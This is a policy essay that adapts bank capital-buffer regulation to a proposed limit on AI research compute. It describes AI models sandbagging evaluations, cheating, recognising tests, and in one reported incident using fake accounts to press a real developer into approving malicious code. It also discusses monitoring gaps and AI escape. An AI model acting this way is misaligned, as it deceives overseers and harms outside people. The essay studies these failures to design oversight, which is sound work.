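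An alarm counts as false here if the final estimate of the trend contradicted it, but credit may still have been unsafe. American credit grew so fast after 2003 that it raised the estimated trend for earlier years, which made the gaps in those years look smaller. A severe banking crisis followed in 2007, and banks with more capital would have been better prepared for it. But an alarm almost six years early is hard to defend in public, and borrowers pay for it in the meantime.

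### Does the credit gap still predict crises?

The econometrician James Hamilton argues that nobody should use the Hodrick–Prescott filter for any purpose. Drehmann and Yetman (2018) summarise his objections in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*. The filter can create patterns that aren't in the data, so credit that moved at random would still seem to go through smooth booms and busts. It also treats the newest data differently from data in the middle of a series. The way economists normally use it, including their choice of smoothing parameter, conflicts with the statistical theory behind it.

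Hamilton would instead forecast each quarter's credit ratio from its values about five years earlier and treat the forecast error as the gap. If the forecast were 140% and the actual ratio 150%, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

Drehmann and Yetman accept these criticisms but judge each measure by how well it predicts banking crises, because nobody can observe "excessive" credit directly. They tested six measures on 42 economies and 34 crises, using only data up to the date of each forecast. The Basel gap did best in each of the last seven quarters before a crisis. Simple growth in the credit ratio over five years did almost as well, and the difference was never statistically significant. Hamilton's method mostly had no significant predictive power, because the estimates behind its forecasts were unstable. It did much better when the researchers estimated it on the whole sample, but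 a regulator would not have had the later data.

The same economists later improved Hamilton's method in *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020) by using one forecasting equation for 41 economies instead of a separate one for each. The revised method predicted crises slightly better than the Basel gap, and a regulator using it would have made about one fewer wrong decision in ten years. Others are still adjusting the filter itself. *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), by economists at the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, adapts it to emerging markets.

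Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina object instead that the gap tends to rise when the economy is weak. Suppose a country's credit is 150, its GDP is 100, and the gap is 2. If GDP falls by 4% and credit stays the same, the ratio of credit to GDP rises from 150% to about 156%. Ignoring any change in the trend, the gap rises to a little over 8, and the formula raises the buffer from zero to almost 2% in the middle of a recession. A regulator could avoid this by using inflation-adjusted credit per person, which Drehmann and Yetman found predicted crises about as well.

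Most of these criticisms hold. The gap is too inaccurate to justify a formula that sets a separate capital requirement for every extra point, and Repullo and Saurina are right that officials shouldn't follow it in a recession. Hamilton's theoretical objections are also sound, although the indicator based on them is only slightly better. But the gap can still be useful as a warning, because a measure can be wrong by several points and still be unusually high before most crises.

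An AI regulator can avoid the largest error that Edge and Meisenzahl found by using growth over a fixed period, such as the past year, because this requires no trend estimate that later data could change. Errors in the original measurements would remain, and AI companies are still finding serious ones in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had overlooked for eleven months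 a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous use, and had to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse.

### How banks made their assets look safer

Since the mid-2000s, regulators have let many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much it would then lose. Lower estimates produce lower weights, so the bank needs less capital.

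A bank can understate its risks without lying. It might estimate defaults from a period with no deep recession, or group a doubtful borrower with sounder ones. Each choice may be defensible, but a bank that always makes the choice showing less risk ends up with too little capital for the risks it has.

The Basel Committee responded with an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach, in which regulators set the weights. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of £100 billion under the standardised approach and £55 billion under its own models. A 7% capital ratio would require £7 billion of capital under the standardised approach but only £3.85 billion under the bank's models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to £72.5 billion, so it needs about £5.1 billion.

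The floor limits how much a bank can gain from favourable modelling, but doesn't eliminate it. It doesn't affect a bank whose models give £80 billion. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are unusually safe, because once the bank has reached the floor, replacing a risky borrower with a safer one may no longer reduce the capital it needs.

### How AI test results can mislead

An AI company has even more freedom than a bank, because it can choose which tests to run and which results to pass on. Suppose a model averages 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 3 between attempts. If the company runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, it will report about 45 on average, a genuine result that makes the model look weaker than it is.

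Outside evaluators may have trouble noticing such choices. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. A regulator that depended on information from a company would be relying on that company's honesty. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reported its results selectively, and 212 benchmarks leave less room for selection than a handful would.

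A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. Lifland and colleagues think a regulator could probably detect this by giving the model a little extra training on similar tasks. That shouldn't be enough to teach it a major new skill, so a sudden jump in its scores would suggest that it already had the skill. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs of such training.

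Models may also hold back on tests without being told to. METR checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having AI review the model's written reasoning and asking OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically but often cheated, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved.

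Measures of good behaviour can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

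The institute replayed that scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but said more often that they thought they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognising the test explains the improvement. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators can no longer learn much about the model's behaviour in real use when it suspects it is being tested, though this doesn't prove that it would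 behave worse elsewhere.

These distortions add up in a throttle based on the distance between capabilities and safeguards. A model that underperforms in tests makes capabilities look weaker, and a model that behaves well only in tests makes safeguards look stronger. Both make the distance look smaller, which loosens the limit.

A reassuring result may have little support, as METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows. Anthropic had judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called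 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also believed its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they too depended on what the company chose to write. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the model may have hidden capabilities and may recognize tests without evaluators noticing. A regulator would be wrong to loosen a limit because of this low rating, since it depends on the model's weak capabilities and can't be carried over to a stronger model.

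### Working just below a threshold

Thresholds give companies another reason to manage their results. Suppose a rule cut the share of compute a company could use for research from 60% to 15% as soon as capability was four doublings ahead of monitoring. A company with 100,000 chips would lose the use of 45,000 for research when its lead went from 3.99 doublings to 4.01. To avoid that, it might postpone a test, divide a project between two models or stop training just short of the threshold. Under a sloping rule that removed 11,250 chips from research for each doubling, it would lose 225 for the same change.

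Mehta adds that companies find it harder to time releases around a threshold that moves. He warns that if stricter rules apply only after a milestone, companies may race to reach it first or hide that they have reached it. Gradual, predictable changes reduce both temptations.

Even careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report. It may have had good reasons, but if companies can redefine their own thresholds, a result can change even when the model hasn't. A regulator should therefore set the definitions and,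 when it revises them, publish results under both the old and new versions.

### Comparing several measures

Using several indicators makes gaming harder, because a company has to distort all of them convincingly. It can also reduce honest errors, depending on how officials combine the indicators. Suppose each of four indicators catches 67% of dangerous periods and gives false alarms in 10% of calm ones, and that their errors are independent.

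| When officials act | Dangerous periods caught | False alarms in calm periods |
|---|---|---|
| The only indicator gives an alarm | 67% | 10% |
| Any of four indicators gives an alarm | 99% | 34% |
| At least two of four give an alarm | 89% | 5% |

When officials have several measures of the same danger, waiting until two agree works better than relying on one. They should still act on the worst result across different dangers.

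Using several indicators helps less if they fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested could distort four behavioural tests at once, so their agreement would be very weak evidence. It is better to combine indicators that fail for different reasons, such as compute records, private capability tests and incidents in real use.

Mehta's main remedy for gaming is to make companies disclose two scores for a model's autonomy and reach, their own and a standardised one. Regulators would publish the rules for the standardised score, written so that any trained evaluator would get the same result. Auditors could penalise serious misreporting. If a company scored an agent's autonomy at 0.4 and the standard rules gave 0.8, anyone could ask the company to explain the difference.

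A floor copied from banking would count that agent's autonomy as at least 0.58, which is 72.5% of 0.8. This would be too generous at first, because AI regulators have no equivalent of the years of actual defaults that bank supervisors can compare with a model's predictions. Regulators could begin by counting a company's own score only if it was stricter than the standard one, and allow a discount once the company's scores had predicted real incidents better than the standard scores.

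Regulators should also publish an error range for each measure. The UK institute's 9 cases in 43 attempts come to 21%, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35% (a 95% confidence interval, assuming the attempts were independent). More attempts would narrow the range but would not correct a bias that affects every attempt, such as test recognition. Evaluators have to estimate such biases separately and widen the range to include them.

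### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for results that the company hasn't reported. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

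In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. These evaluators should be experts who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

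OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, but all four could miss a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope.

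Redactions can leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator with full access could therefore still misread the evidence, and other experts can't offer a better interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. A regulator setting a legal limit would need the unredacted version, even if the public received a shorter one.

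Current outside checks on AI developers are weaker than bank examination. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't end the inspection. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

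METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Outside scrutiny has also uncovered at least one error, because Anthropic discovered the transcripts with the fourth hacking incident while collecting material for METR. These are good reasons to want evaluators inside the companies, but they don't address Gyges's point about authority. For a binding throttle, the law would have to guarantee the evaluators' access.

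### Acting on an uncertain reading

If evaluators publish a range, officials can base the limit on the worse end. Suppose evaluators estimate that capability is three doublings ahead of monitoring, but could be anywhere from two to four. Under the illustrative rule that lowers the research share from 60% of compute at one doubling to 15% at five, the share would be 37.5% at the central estimate and 26.25% at the worse end. Under Tadepalli's equation, research would be about 15% slower at the lower share. If the central estimate was right but officials took six months to confirm it, the company would have lost almost four weeks of progress.

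Four weeks is little to lose if the alternative is an irreversible catastrophe. Gaming strengthens the case for caution, because it tends to make the central estimate too low. A cautious rule also rewards openness. If the company gave evaluators enough access to narrow the range to between 2.75 and 3.25, it could use about 8,400 more of every 100,000 chips for research. A company that refused a test should get the strictest setting the test could have produced, because otherwise it would gain by hiding bad results.

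False alarms still do harm. They delay medicines and other useful products, and could hold up models that would help with safety research. After several false alarms, legislators may stop trusting the indicator and abolish the limit just before they need it.

Caution can also make an indicator useless. If its range of error covers the whole scale, the worse end always gives the strictest limit, and the throttle becomes a permanent cap. The American credit gap would have come close to this, because adding its typical error of 5.4 points would have triggered the maximum buffer at every reading above 4.6. Officials should admit when an indicator is too imprecise to guide the setting, and defend their choice on other evidence. If the range is narrow enough, they could act on the central estimate for harms that society can repair and on the worse end for irreparable ones.

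## How fast should the limit tighten and loosen?

An AI limit should tighten within weeks and loosen over many months. Bank regulators do the opposite with the countercyclical buffer, giving banks up to a year's notice of an increase but letting reductions take effect immediately. If regulators copied that timetable for AI, frontier models could improve a great deal between the first warning and the first restriction.

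### Five delays before a limit takes effect

Before officials can act, they need data and time to recognise what the data mean. They then have to decide, give companies notice, and wait for the companies to change what they do.

For banks, these stages can add up to about two years. Quarterly figures for credit and GDP usually come out around three months after the quarter ends. A single high reading is weak evidence, so a cautious committee might wait for two more. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which sets the buffer, meets about once a quarter. It announces its decisions quickly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), for example, came out 11 days after the meeting. Banks then have up to twelve months to comply. They often start adjusting as soon as they hear the news, but lending can take a few more months to respond.

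AI regulators could get data sooner. Companies could report their compute use every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, and evaluators inside a company could test a model before its release.

Recognition would probably take longer. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months. It added, based on only six data points, that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that an update with more long tasks confirmed the faster pace in January 2026. Task length would have grown about fivefold at that pace in the ten months between the two reports.

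Forecasters have had the same trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast that, by the end of 2026, the best models would manage tasks that take people about 24 hours. By early March that forecast already looked too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The author doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them, so a regulator could wait a long time for a precise figure.

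Officials can shorten this stage by deciding in advance which readings count as an acceleration. The table gives rough estimates for a bank buffer and for an AI regulator that has done this.

| Stage | Bank buffer | Prepared AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Recognition | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Decision | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Notice | 12 months | None |
| Effect | 3 months | 2 weeks |
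| Total | 26 months | About 3 months |

The AI column assumes that evaluators already work inside the companies and that officials can act between scheduled meetings. It also assumes a cap on research compute, which companies can obey within days by moving chips to other work. A waiting period would take longer to have an effect, because it changes nothing until a company finishes its next model.

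### What a delay costs

Suppose a measure of capability stands at M₀ when tightening first becomes justified, and doubles every D months. After T months it has doubled T/D times, so it has reached:

M₀ × 2^(T/D)

If T is the total delay and D is the doubling time, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the limit acts. With a doubling time of four months, a twelve-month delay allows three doublings, or eightfold growth. A three-month delay allows about 1.7-fold growth.

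METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* counts only the trend from 2024 on and gives tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. *WeirdML time horizons* uses a different set of tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 5.8. AI models estimated how long a human researcher would need for those tasks, because the author couldn't afford to pay people to do them.

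| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 4.3 months (METR's update) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 4.8 months (WeirdML) | 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 7 months (METR's older trend) | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |

The measurements disagree, but all of them imply that capability grows substantially during a year's delay. Officials can also use the calculation in reverse to find the longest delay they can accept. If they are willing to let capability grow by a factor of F before the limit takes effect, the longest delay is D × log₂F, where D is the doubling time. If they would accept growth of 50%, and the doubling time is 4.3 months, they have about two and a half months for all five stages.

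Eightfold growth in task length doesn't mean eight times the danger, partly because safeguards improve in the meantime. But the formula assumes a steady pace, and a limit matters most when the pace is rising. If AI research sped up and capability doubled every month, even the prepared regulator's three months would allow eightfold growth.

### Banking's answer to late warnings

Bank regulators have mostly stopped trying to raise the buffer at exactly the right time. Many now set a positive neutral rate, which keeps the buffer above zero in normal times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that at least 17 jurisdictions have adopted this approach or are doing so, with rates from 0.5% to 2%. The Committee endorsed positive neutral rates as a voluntary option in 2022 and later repeated that it "supports and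 sees benefits" in them (Basel Committee, 2024).

Britain's experience shows why regulators changed their minds. The Bank of England announced a neutral rate of 1% in April 2016 and asked banks to start with 0.5%. It dropped the requirement in July, after the vote to leave the European Union, and reached 1% only in late 2018, a year after announcing the increase. In 2019 it raised the neutral rate to 2% and gave banks a year to comply. The pandemic began before the increase took effect, and in March 2020 the Bank cut the buffer from 1% to zero. Banks did not have to meet the 2% rate until July 2023.

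No credit indicator would have predicted the referendum or the pandemic. With a neutral rate, officials have a buffer to release when a shock comes from outside the credit cycle, and less to add when they see a boom coming. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Starting from 2% would have been much better than starting from zero, though still not enough.

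Miettinen and Nier describe a cycle with four phases. In normal conditions, officials build the buffer up to its neutral rate once banks are profitable enough to add capital without cutting loans. They raise it further if warning signs appear. They release it when financial stress threatens lending, and leave it at zero until banks have recovered. If the warning signs fade without financial stress, officials lower the buffer only to the neutral rate, because going below that would bring little benefit and rebuilding it would take time.

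A neutral rate also lets officials ask banks for more capital without evidence of excessive credit. The original approach required that evidence, and banks could dispute it. For countries with poor data, Miettinen and Nier suggest an even simpler rule, with one fixed rate in normal times and zero in a crisis.

*BoE's planned procyclical capital hike bewilders banks* reports that bankers and former regulators objected to the Bank of England's plan to raise a buffer meant for booms while its own monetary policy committee expected a recession. They were right about the buffer's original purpose, but a weak economy is a good reason to delay an increase only if banks are short of capital or profits. The increases since the pandemic had no significant effect on overall lending in Europe.

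Banks also dislike the cost. The industry group UK Finance claims that capital rules have led British banks to accumulate up to £54 billion of extra capital, according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*, although that figure covers more than the neutral rate. A neutral rate raises total requirements unless officials reduce others, and shareholders may lose from a requirement that benefits everybody else. When Britain moved to 2%, the Bank of England lowered other requirements to offset the increase, so that more of the same total could be released.

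Another reason for doubt is that regulators have seldom had to cut a buffer below its neutral rate, because most countries adopted their neutral rates after the pandemic. Hong Kong did so in October 2024, when it halved its buffer to 0.5% to support lending.

### A throttle that is on by default

The equivalent for AI is a moderate limit that applies before anyone has proved that progress is accelerating. Officials would tighten it when warnings appeared and loosen it when companies produced evidence that safeguards had caught up.

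The illustrative rule lets companies use between 15% and 60% of their compute for capabilities research, and officials could start at the midpoint of 37.5%. Under Tadepalli's equation, research would then run at about 81% of its speed at 60%. If capability growth slows in proportion, and capability would otherwise double every 4.3 months, it grows 4.8-fold in a twelve-month delay instead of 6.9-fold. Cutting the delay to three months would help much more, because capability then grows only 1.6-fold even with no default limit.

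The greater benefit of a default limit may be that regulators can tighten it by changing a number, because auditors already know how each company classifies its compute and companies have already built the systems they need to comply. In August, Lifland and colleagues disagreed about whether to slow development aggressively at once, but all wanted to start moderate pacing immediately to gain experience. They warned that a government planning to wait for a particular milestone, such as the automation of all coding, might change its mind. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached the milestone, it might also have passed more dangerous ones.

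Legislators would have to write the AI law so that it allows limits before any finding of "dangerous acceleration." Hong Kong had to amend its banking law in 2023 because it had allowed a buffer above zero only when credit growth was excessive.

The case for a default limit is weaker in one respect than the case for a neutral rate, because bank buffers cost the economy little in normal times, whereas a default AI limit slows useful research every day it is in force. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff very unlikely could reasonably prefer a mild default that mainly keeps the system running, such as a two-week waiting period and regular compute reports. The more weight officials give to a takeoff that happens too fast for their data to show it in time, the stricter the default should be.

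### Averages for the setting, triggers for emergencies

Averaging capability growth smooths out the jumps between models, but the average is slow to reflect a change in pace. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, which raises growth from 1.7 doublings a year to three. After three months, a twelve-month average would have risen only to 2.0, and it would take a full year to reach three. A three-month average would reach three in a quarter of the time, but a single new model can distort it.

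Mehta proposes using the average of recent readings to set the normal level of the requirements, but tightening them immediately when certain events occur, such as a model crossing a preset threshold for dangerous capabilities. The average is hard to manipulate with one well-timed result, and the event triggers allow an urgent response without waiting for the average to change.

Other triggers might include the theft of a frontier model or a model's escape from its developer's control. Officials would need to define each trigger precisely enough that they could tell whether it had occurred without holding a meeting.

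Some triggers would turn out to be mistakes. If a mistaken trigger cut a company's research share from 37.5% to 15% for a month, research would slow by about a third and the company would lose roughly ten days of progress. That is a tolerable loss in exchange for time to investigate. To stop mistakes from lasting, the law could make an emergency setting expire after, say, 60 days unless officials published reasons for keeping it.

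### Why the order reverses

Bank regulators tighten slowly and release quickly, as many did in March 2020, for the same reason: they are trying to keep credit available.

An AI company can adapt to a sudden restriction more easily than a bank can, because it can save a half-trained model, resume later, and use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. The restriction still does damage if there aren't enough customers to keep the chips busy, particularly if the company borrowed to buy them. The Bank of England's committee warned in June that lenders to AI companies could be at risk if demand for compute proved lower than expected. A severe and lasting limit could have that effect, so officials should publish the range of possible settings well in advance, even if they give no notice of a particular change.

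Loosening is more dangerous for AI than for banks, because whatever has built up under the limit, called an overhang, becomes usable at once. For example, a company might have 100,000 chips and use 60% of them for capabilities research. A limit cuts that share to 15%, while the company's total compute doubles every year.

| | Total chips | Research chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 100,000 | 60,000 |
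| Two years later, limit still in force | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| The day after the limit ends | 400,000 | 240,000 |

Without a limit, the company would also have had 240,000 research chips by then, but it would have reached that number gradually, and people would have seen the models it built along the way. Instead, its research compute quadruples all at once. Tadepalli's equation implies that the speed of progress would almost double even if the company's research labour stayed the same. If AI did most of the research, the increase could be closer to fourfold.

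When Britain ended the "corset", its curb on the growth of bank deposits, the money supply jumped mostly because hidden business returned to the statistics. Loosening a limit on AI development would instead produce a real increase in research.

Methods can accumulate too. Researchers may think of improvements that they aren't allowed to use, or can't test, and apply them all when the limit ends. Fewer would accumulate if new methods depend on computing experiments, because the limit would then also slow the discovery of methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that methods depend on such experiments in their forecast of AI task lengths.

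### The "dry tinder" problem

The most detailed argument about overhang concerns Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China to hold back AI software while compute keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings.

Under the plan, the pause on software begins around 2030. Compute then grows about fivefold a year, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase in compute, it would be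 about 600 times faster than in 2030 and take less than a day.

The fivefold figure is uncertain, and the result is sensitive to it. The LessWrong estimate of how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow a takeoff ranged from 3.5 to 8 times. If two tenfold increases in compute each sped up the explosion by the same factor, it would be 12 to 64 times faster, and a year would shrink to between six days and a month. Nobody has tested such estimates on changes this large. Still, at any point in the range, governments would have very little time to respond.

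Davidson adds that unused software would make things worse. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could immediately adopt all the forbidden ones. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to start an explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

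How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and proposed a deterrent, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips in them would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

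Davidson doubts this would work. The victim would have to detect the cheating within days, even though the cheater could use millions of AI workers to look for holes in the monitoring. The victim would then have to destroy the cheater's data centres before the cheater could defend them or copy its best models elsewhere.

He worries most that the victim would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheater, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have just over half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost everything except the chips they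 kept in storage, it would have about a tenth as much.

Davidson suggests that governments could remove the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy with nobody able to stop it. I think his objection to the human version is the stronger argument, since a threat so damaging to carry out is a poor foundation for a limit that has to last for decades.

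### Growing through hardware or through software

Davidson's alternative is the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities improve slowly through better software. With fewer chips in the world, capabilities would grow less explosively if the arrangement broke down.

The AI Futures Project prefers to grow through hardware because it expects that to be safer while the deal holds. With plenty of compute, companies can get high performance from very large models that reason in ordinary language people can read. With less compute, they would have more reason to use "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. Hardware is also easier to watch than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that most AI chips sit in enormous data centres that are very hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can leak to a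 secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a secret project would struggle to compete with much larger lawful ones.

Davidson accepts most of these advantages. He thinks better security could reduce leaks, and that companies could favour algorithms that only work with a lot of compute. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If neuralese proves too dangerous, governments can permit more data centres, whereas if they build the data centres first and then find that they can't detect cheating, they have to persuade everyone to destroy them.

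That is a good argument when a deal might last ten years or more, but a weaker one for a national limit. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States could slow down alone for a year or so before China caught up, and they consider the overhang less important in that case. At Plan A's rate of growth, one year multiplies compute by five and makes an explosion about three times faster, which is serious but far less than 25-fold.

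A cap on the share of compute used for research has the same weakness as Plan A, because it lets total compute grow. Officials could track the danger by publishing how many more chips each company could put into research if the limit ended tomorrow. In the example above, that number rises from 45,000 on the first day to 180,000 after two years. If it kept rising, officials could also restrict new data centres, or raise the permitted amount slowly while safeguards were still keeping up.

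### Release by steps, by date or by evidence

Officials can keep an orderly release from causing a sudden jump in research compute by capping how fast each company's may grow, but the right cap isn't obvious. In the example, the company has 60,000 research chips and wants to return to using 60% of its compute for research, while its total compute keeps doubling every year. If its permitted research compute rises by 10% a month, this takes about three years. At 20% a month it takes eleven months, but research compute then grows at a rapid rate of almost ninefold a year.

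Steps also give officials time to check whether new models are harder to monitor than the previous ones, and to stop if they are. Several bank regulators have introduced the neutral rate in steps. The Czech Republic planned four steps of 0.25% over two years, and the Netherlands planned two steps of 1%. The Basel Committee notes that a fixed path gives banks clarity but leaves officials less room to respond if conditions change, so some regulators made each step depend on the state of the banks.

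Banks can plan more easily for a release when regulators say how long it will last. When the Bank of England cut its buffer rate to zero in March 2020, it said it expected to keep it there for at least twelve months, and that banks would have the usual year's notice of any later increase. Poland's regulators say that, in principle, they won't require banks to restore the neutral buffer until at least two years after a release. These statements reassure banks that they can safely use the capital.

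For AI, the useful promise is the opposite, that a tight limit will last for some minimum period. Hospitals and software companies could then plan how to use the time, and AI companies would gain less by keeping staff and training data ready in case the limit loosened early. But a fixed end date is risky, because AI companies could spend the last months preparing the largest training run they could afford and start it as soon as the limit expired, even if safeguards had fallen further behind.

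Release by evidence deals with that risk. Sweden's regulator, for example, will start to rebuild a released buffer when the economy is clearly recovering and banks have absorbed their losses. An AI regulator might require evaluators to show, two quarters in a row, that monitoring catches planted sabotage on tasks of a certain length. But the evidence may never be good enough, or companies may train their models to pass. A limit that never loosens would also be hard to defend. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government than rules which only tighten.

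The three methods work best together. After an emergency tightening, the tighter limit might stay in place for at least three months. Officials would then need two good readings in a row before raising the permitted research compute, and could raise it by no more than 10% a month. One bad reading would stop the increases, and a new trigger would reverse them. Loosening the limit should require more evidence than tightening it, because a company can make up for some lost research later, but nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread.

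A schedule like this controls the release of unused compute only when officials choose to loosen the limit. If a court struck down the limit or a new government abolished it, every company could use all its unused compute at once. The amount of unused compute therefore matters even with a good release plan, and officials who expect strong opposition to the limit should let less build up.

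## Who should set the limit, and how can they resist pressure to loosen it?

A small committee with its own legal powers should set the limit, and the limit should stay in force unless the committee votes to change it. Bank regulators' experience supports both ideas, although the evidence that independence helps is weaker than many people assume. The committee could resist ordinary lobbying, but not a government determined to abolish the limit.

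Tightening during a boom is unpopular because the costs are immediate and visible, while nobody can prove that it prevented a crisis. Suppose a limit costs the economy $10 billion a year and removes a 2% annual chance of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The limit is well worth having, because it saves $40 billion a year on average. But even without it, a four-year term of office would have a 92% chance of passing with no disaster, so a government that abolished the limit could probably claim faster growth and no harm.

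Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, compares loosening bank rules in good times to buying less insurance. Lending and profits rise at first, which he calls a "sugar high". People gradually forget how much the last crisis cost. One study he cites found that GDP in advanced economies was about 6% lower three and a half years after a crisis began.

### Do regulators hold back before elections?

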